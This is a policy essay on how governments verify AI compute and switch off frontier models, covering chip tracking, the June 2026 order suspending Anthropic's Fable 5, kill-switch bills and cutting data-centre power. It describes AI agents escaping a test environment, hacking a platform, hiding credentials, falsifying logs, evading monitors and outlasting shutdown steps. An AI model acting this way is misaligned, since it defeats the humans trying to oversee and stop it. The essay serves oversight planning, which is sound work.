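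Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), they must treat a failure to provide enough information as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

These checks mostly concern who the customer is and who owns it, but a few touch on the job itself. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the same department previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules,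 and supported a bill to extend its powers.

### Location checks in law and in products

A location check can reveal that a chip has left the site its owner declared. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) explains the most popular method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a message that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay.

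A server can limit where a chip could be by timing the chip's reply to a message, and developers have demonstrated this method on H100s. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If that server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. A smuggler can make a chip appear further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer, because the signal cannot travel faster. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method fails if someone extracts the secret key that proves the chip's identity, because another device near the server could then answer in its place.

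Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind on exported chips. A July revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted site audits and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version 42 to 0. That version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026).

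By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from communication delays and data sent by the servers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict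 guidelines attached* adds that the software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small share of the world's stock, and that Nvidia will also carry out physical inspections. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who don't comply.

All these measures give information to the United States, but that information may be of no use to the government of the country where the chips are. China has treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed it, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. A government that wants location data for its own purposes needs either a chipmaker it trusts or its own reporting rules. Malaysia has chosen reporting rules, and its trade minister said in November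 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Training, inference and the inside of a model

A government might want to forbid new training runs but let companies keep serving their existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange large updates, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly send out short pieces of text. Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic about recognising the difference, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it can be done from power readings. They disagree mainly because Heim and colleagues have in mind ordinary cloud customers, who have no reason to disguise their work, while Scher and Thiergart have in mind a government that will.

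They would prefer to make training impractical by limiting the connections. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, comes to 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a link of 10 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, but the same link could carry more than a million characters of text every second. Compression would reduce the 44 hours, so inspectors would have to set the limit low enough to allow for it.

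Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests requiring proof of what more than 95 per cent of a data centre's computation was for, which would leave developers at most 5 per cent for generating such answers in secret.

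Trade secrets restrict every method that involves examining a computer's work closely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. It also warns that Confidential Computing is unlikely to be secure against every state. Limiting the results of an inspector's tests to a pass or a fail partly solves the problem, because it makes it hard to smuggle out a model, but the inspector then learns very little about why a test failed.

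Even a perfect record of the computation would leave out much of what a government wants to know. An inspector might confirm that a run took 3 × 10^25 operations and used the declared data, and still not know whether the model would resist being shut down or help someone make a weapon. The UN board concludes that current techniques for studying the inner workings of AI models are inadequate for reliably verifying those models to other parties. Inspectors can also test the model's behaviour, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is in its early stages. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a developer obeyed a rule from whether the rule makes anyone safer. A government can therefore verify compliance with a compute threshold more easily than it can verify that a model is safe.

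### Inspection by a state that owns the data centres

Most of the cryptography is meant either to keep a developer's secrets from the inspector or to stop the developer from deceiving an inspector who cannot look directly. A state that owns the data centre needs it less, because its engineers can log in as administrators, read the code, see the list of jobs and copy the weights.

Even a state that owns none of the computers has an easier task at home than abroad. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for a case in which the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be working together under a hostile government. A domestic regulator can usually trust at least one of them. If it trusts the chipmaker, for example, it can read the chips' built-in performance counters instead of using separate power sensors. A state can therefore probably skip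 most of the cryptography for domestic control, as long as it has enough people who can interpret the data.

In China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large computing operations of their own, and the national monitoring platform has no reported check on what a job does. Officials could demand administrator access, but they would then depend on the company's staff to show them everything. Officials also have good reason to distrust the built-in features of American chips. A company may worry that model weights it hands to officials will reach a competitor, and collecting many firms' models in one government office would create an attractive target for spies.

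Other governments would have little reason to believe the results. A state that inspects its own companies is itself under suspicion from other states. If it controls the chips, the keys and the staff, it can produce a signed log of anything it likes, and its employees may be afraid to contradict it when foreigners interview them. The American government would have the same difficulty convincing China, although it has more potential witnesses outside its control, including private companies, journalists and courts. Centralisation may make it easier for a state to learn what its data centres are doing, but harder to convince others.

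Evidence is convincing only if it comes from equipment or people that the doubting side has been able to check. The UN board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. It also reports that experts disagree widely about hardware verification. Optimists think reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. A state that may one day want to prove something to its rivals has a reason to make its developers keep hashed records now, even if it does not need them itself. Inspectors can rerun the training later only if the checkpoints and data were saved.

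## Ordering a company to switch off a model

A government that knows which company runs a model can order the company to stop running it. This requires a legal power that the company will respect, but no inspectors in the data centre. The United States used such a power against Anthropic in June 2026. The order took effect within hours, although lawyers still disagree about whether it was lawful.

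### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against uses such as hacking, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected customers. American and British officials reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes its terms. Anthropic now needed a Commerce Department licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

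Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By Anthropic's count, Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed online.

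Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never sent one this broad. This letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq (2026).

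Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon found problems with it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

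A more basic problem is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival might train a copy on millions of answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled software, which a determined engineer can also take apart.

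Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, which the two sides disputed. A control on the weights alone would be easier to defend, but it would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

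### What each side said, and how the dispute ended

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so most of what is known about the reasons comes from officials and the press. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

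Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that almost nobody could release a new model if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak.

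Outsiders had too little evidence to settle the matter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who had seen the findings and thought they showed ordinary defensive work, but the institute consistently criticizes such regulation. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the order withdrawn, none of which was explained in the order.

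Anthropic complained in June that the order did not come from a transparent process based on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having the power to block models. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by independent experts and for the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the risks that the tests would cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which made the lack of published criteria look worse.

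The two sides negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to certain trusted partners. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious uses of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. The government therefore gained some influence over later releases that no statute gave it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

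### Why the order worked

The order depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic had offices, staff and customers in the United States, and much to lose from a criminal case. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes a former Commerce adviser, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access. Anthropic could have kept Fable online for ordinary users and argued the point in court. Instead it complied and complained afterwards, as most large companies probably would if they had 90 minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties.

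Anthropic was also able to comply because it held the weights centrally. Its customers used the model over the internet and had no copies of their own, so the company could cut them all off by refusing their requests. It could not have done this if the weights had been published. Companies can connect to a centrally held model in many ways, however, and Mondaq advised them to check their internal tools, software agents and outside suppliers for connections that might still lead to the suspended models. Anthropic could close those connections only because it, or a supplier under contract to it, controlled the servers that ran the models.

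The order was narrower than a "kill switch." It kept foreign nationals from using the models, but it did not require Anthropic to stop the chips or delete the weights, or forbid its American employees to use the models internally. Cutting off public access may be enough when the risk is public misuse. A model acting on its own inside the company's network would be harder to stop, because the government would also need the company to cut off the model's access to the company's systems.

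In the June case, Anthropic's engineers could still switch Fable off and on as they liked. If a company refused to switch off a model, or no longer could, the government would have to cut off the company's electricity or network instead.

### Requests without an order

Governments can also ask a company to restrict a model without ordering it to. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed to a limited release but said the process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic's models were offline at the time, so OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused.

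If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order on the same subject. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another official who said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The penalties changed Anthropic's behaviour, since its opinion of the jailbreak had stayed the same.

In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would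 not help develop new attacks.

The companies may have agreed to more in private, so the statement does not prove that they refused. But it does illustrate that voluntary arrangements are limited because the company decides how much of a request to accept. Requests still have some advantages. An agency can make one without finding a statute that fits, and it can ask about research that no customer has used, which export rules and most proposed shutdown laws would not easily cover.

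### The American bills

Several members of Congress want to replace this improvisation with a statute. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

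The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, valued at the market price of renting it from an American cloud company. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that is 40 million chip-hours, or about 16,700 chips running for 100 days. A system would be covered only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

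Companies covered by the act would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or switching customers to an earlier version. An abrupt shutdown could itself do harm if a hospital or a power company relied on the model.

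The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
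- a loss-of-control scenario, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users as far as possible and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check by audit or inspection, and report to Congress. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. That is about 15 days' revenue for a company that barely met the revenue test, but only three and a half hours' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The bill also provides for court orders, which would be a more serious threat to the largest firms.

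A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so it would not delay an urgent shutdown. The bill does not say when an order expires.

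The act would probably not have authorised the order of June 2026, because the jailbreak had apparently been found in testing and nobody had shown that it had caused any harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act might not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because that began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test had ended once the model was inside another company's systems, but it would have to make that argument during an emergency. The act would not cover a new company with a powerful model and no revenue.

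The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would fill part of this gap. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any incident occurred and before the model reached the public.

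Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave the decision to the companies. They would have to build an emergency shutdown into any advanced model they sold in the United States, but the government could not activate it. This would reduce the risk of abuse by officials, but it would do little if a company underestimated the danger or did not want to lose the revenue.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to speed his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul proposed a committee to study the subject instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea as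 a delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). President Donald Trump is also unsympathetic to the bills. On 14 September, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

### Objections to a statutory kill switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He argues that companies might treat the legal standard as sufficient and stop competing to be safer, and that the law would burden American developers while Chinese ones carried on. He also warns that a government that can switch off an information technology can abuse that power, and he sees a conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Congress considered a similar emergency power over the internet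 in 2010 and dropped it, partly for this reason.

The objection about speed is right for some emergencies. An AI agent may need only minutes to break into a network, and if three departments must consult before ordering a shutdown, the order will come too late. But it could still stop the same model from attacking again the next day. The bill's requirement that companies keep a working shutdown mechanism may be more useful than the order, because a company can use the mechanism without waiting for the government. Lieu and Moran similarly argue that people must keep the ability to control what they build.

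Thierer's worry about abuse is harder to answer, though the June order weakens it as an argument against legislation. The government has already switched off a model through a confidential letter, with no published test for when it may do so. By contrast, the act would require a defined incident, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the order in court. Officials could still use export controls again, however, unless Congress also limited those.

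*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left unclear who may trigger a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official and lists the available measures, so the criticism applies mainly to when those measures are justified. The Act's definition of loss of control is very broad. Models often do things their developers did not intend, and a strict reader could count an agent that deleted the wrong files as a "loss-of-control scenario". The Act requires an order to be proportionate, which would help the company in court but not in the first few days after the order.

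Paul raised a similar concern about Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that checks prescriptions. A threshold of $100 million in computing would exclude most such specialised software, but not a prescription service built on a large general model, which would stop working if the model did. The provision for switching to a backup or an earlier version is meant for such cases.

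### Britain and the European Union

A proposal in the British Parliament would direct emergency powers at data centres instead of AI developers. This is attractive because many of the models used in Britain belong to foreign companies, and a minister has more power over a building in Britain than over a head office in California. But a data centre often serves many customers, who would all lose service if it were shut down, and a foreign developer could keep serving British users from servers abroad.

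The European Union already has a statutory power to have a model withdrawn from its market. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can evaluate such a model and demand access to it. The Commission can then request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

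The procedure suits a risk that develops over months. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. National authorities can act more directly on AI systems, as opposed to the general-purpose models underneath them. They can order the operator to correct or withdraw a system within at most 15 working days, and can restrict it themselves if the operator does nothing.

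European regulators can move faster under other laws. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI complied with a law that wasn't written with such models in mind. But the model kept running everywhere else, as it could after a withdrawal under the AI Act if the provider kept its servers and other customers outside the Union.

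### Registration and takedown orders in China

China relies more on blocking services before they launch. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. The official testing standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. The test is mostly about content, as the list of 31 censorship risks suggests.

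Registration makes a later shutdown easier, since the regulator already knows the company, the service and the people responsible. Companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a company breaks the rules, the authorities can warn it, order it to make corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. But the rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it, much as it could under the revenue and customer tests in Lieu's bill.

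The CAC has used its powers against many small services. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps, mini-programs that run inside other apps, and AI agents. Many offered features such as faked images of real people, or had not registered. This is good evidence that the CAC can remove a commercial product from public platforms, but these operators had far less bargaining power than a leading AI company.

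In March 2026, the authorities took a different approach to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. OpenClaw had no central service that the CAC could order a company to switch off, so the notices went to the users. A state can easily give such instructions to its own employees, but enforcing them on private users would take much more work.

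For a large company, the best precedent is China's investigation of the ride-hailing firm Didi. On 4 July 2021, two days after announcing the investigation, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. New users could not download it for about 18 months, until January 2023, but people who already had it could keep using it. Chinese law allows companies to challenge administrative decisions in court, but Didi accepted a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and did not fight the case publicly.

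### Speed, legal checks and abuse

The main difference between these systems is what an official has to establish before giving an order.

| Power | When officials can use it | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | When Commerce decides that an export needs a licence | About 90 minutes in June 2026 | Commerce itself, or a court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | After a defined incident outside testing | As soon as practicable | The Secretary within five days, then a federal appeals court |
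| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | After a breach of duties or serious concern about a systemic risk | No fixed deadline, probably weeks or months | The EU's courts |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Before release, or after a violation | Two days in the Didi case | Courts in law, rarely in practice |

The American government acted at least as fast as the Chinese government in the Didi case. China's advantages are that it has already registered the service before it issues an order, and that a company has little hope of overturning the order afterwards. In the United States, Anthropic could turn to the press, members of Congress and the courts, which probably made a long ban more politically damaging for the administration. But the model was offline for 18 days before any of them had a visible effect, and the order ended through private negotiation.

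The government can order a shutdown quickly and still have the order properly reviewed afterwards, as in Lieu's bill. A mistaken shutdown that lasts a few days costs money and disrupts users, but the company still has the weights and can restart the model, as Anthropic did within a day of the controls ending. Congress could further limit the harm from mistakes by making each order lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge renewed it. The government would then have to produce its evidence soon after issuing the order, which Commerce never had to do in June.

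A government can abuse this power most easily when its grounds are vague and its order is secret, because nobody can then check whether it treats competitors the same way. Anthropic claimed that other public models had the same ability as Fable, and the government never published a test that would have shown whether this was true. That made the June order dangerous even if the officials behind it were sincere. Chinese companies face the same uncertainty more often, because the regulator decides what counts as a serious violation and how long the suspension lasts.

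## Cutting off electricity

If a company refuses to switch off a model, or has lost control of it, officials may want to cut off the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could do this both quickly and legally. The paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, covers only US sites where models are already in use.

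### Six steps, and why each can fail

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six levels of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
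| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It holds accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or under the system's influence, and a court order takes time |
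| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs already show signs of trouble. According to Colgan and colleagues, AI agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

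The first five steps would probably not fail independently. If they did, and each had a 20 per cent chance of failing, all five would fail together only about once in 3,000 cases. But a capable system could falsify the monitoring data, and then the developer would see no reason to act, the data-centre operator would doubt the warning, and officials would spend days arguing about whether anything was wrong. Colgan and colleagues therefore think an adversarial system would try to make all the steps fail at once.

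The example is an emergency of moderate size, because in a catastrophe officials might ignore the law. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking, and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where the building's owner rents space to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing unusual. The model's developer cannot intervene, because the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

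The least convincing part of this story is the building owner's refusal to help. A landlord gains little by protecting a criminal agent and could switch off one tenant's machines without affecting the others. Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours in June 2026, and a data-centre company might do the same. But the tenant pays its bills and its logs look normal, so the landlord might fear a lawsuit and ask for a court order first. Colgan and colleagues think that the courts are the realistic route when private firms will not act voluntarily, and that disconnection from the grid is a weak backstop.

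An order to cut the power could fail for several reasons. For example, the agent may be hard to locate, the site may have backup power, or it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply. A finished model is harder to locate than a training run. If an agent can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

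A large data centre usually draws electricity from a high-voltage transmission line through a substation that lowers the voltage. The utility can disconnect the whole site by opening a breaker at the substation. But engineers design data centres to handle a loss of grid power, because outages happen for many ordinary reasons.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how data centers keep running when the grid voltage drops. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.) An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, takes over instantly. Some sites have large units of 2 to 5 MW with battery banks, and others have small units of 3 to 4 kW in each server rack. The batteries only need to last until a backup generator starts. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps the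 power on while a diesel engine starts.

NERC investigated an incident on 10 July 2024 in which a part failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area of Virginia crowded with data centres. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data-centre demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. The utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Many of the data centres switch to backup power if they detect three voltage dips within a minute, and they stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours.

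It happened again in February 2025, with about the same loss, and on a much larger scale on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, published preliminary findings on the July event. A mechanical failure disabled a line in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 per cent.

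Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens inside the data centre during the same event in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates in a fraction of a second, the batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the computers carry on without losing a transaction. The Virginia incidents were accidental tests of what would happen if a government tried to stop those computers by disconnecting them from the grid, and the computers kept running.

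How long a data centre could keep running without grid power depends mostly on fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site needs about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which would fill 20 tanker lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. Operators commonly store enough for half a day to several days. Police could easily stop 20 lorries a day from reaching one address, so a government that cut the grid connection and blocked the deliveries would probably shut the site down within days. This would be fast enough to end a training run that needs months, but much too slow for the agent in the hospital networks.

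Some sites lack full backup, including a growing share of the largest new ones. Cutting the power might therefore stop a giant training cluster immediately, while a small deployment of the finished model kept running in an ordinary colocation building with good generators. The US Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). At about 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, that could power more AI chips than exist in the world, although much of it is at factories and other sites without AI chips.

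Sites with their own gas plants are even harder to cut off, because the utility may have nothing important to disconnect. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of Colossus, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. To stop such a site from outside, officials would have to close a gas pipeline, which involves a different company and different laws. This could work faster than waiting for diesel to run out, since a site that relies on piped gas may store little fuel.

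On-site plants also break down. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that turbines at Colossus developed cracks, according to one person interviewed, and that the site added batteries to reduce the strain. A training cluster's power demand can swing sharply because all its chips start and stop work together. A large grid absorbs these swings more easily than a few turbines can, so owners have a reason to want a grid connection even when they generate their own power. That gives a government some influence over them.

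Someone inside the building can avoid the backup problem by opening the breakers between the UPS and the servers. Many computer rooms have an emergency control that does this, mainly for fires. The utility can't easily do it from outside, so a power cut is fastest at the fourth step of the ladder, when the operator helps or police arrive with an electrician.

If officials did not know which building to enter, they could cut power to a whole district. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) places shutting down power infrastructure in the most extreme of three classes of response, which accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Hospitals and water systems would lose grid power along with the data centre, which might well have better backup generators than they do.

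### Who may order a disconnection in the United States

American grid operators already cut off customers when electricity runs short. NERC's standards require them to plan for this "load shedding", so the switches, procedures and trained staff exist. But when the grid has plenty of electricity, no one has clear authority to cut off a customer whose computers are dangerous.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Secretary of Energy emergency powers. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), issued during a July heatwave, quotes the relevant terms. If the Secretary finds that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or equipment, or other causes, the Secretary may order whatever generation, delivery or transmission will best meet it. A lawyer could argue that "other causes" include a rogue AI system, but a court might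 not accept that a power to require the supply of electricity includes a power to withhold it from one customer.

In practice, the Department has used the section to keep data centres running on their own power. The July order allowed PJM to make data centres start their backup generators as a last resort, which would free grid electricity for other users. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists twelve orders with a similar provision between May and October, counting extensions. An order with the same wording would leave a rogue AI system running on backup generators.

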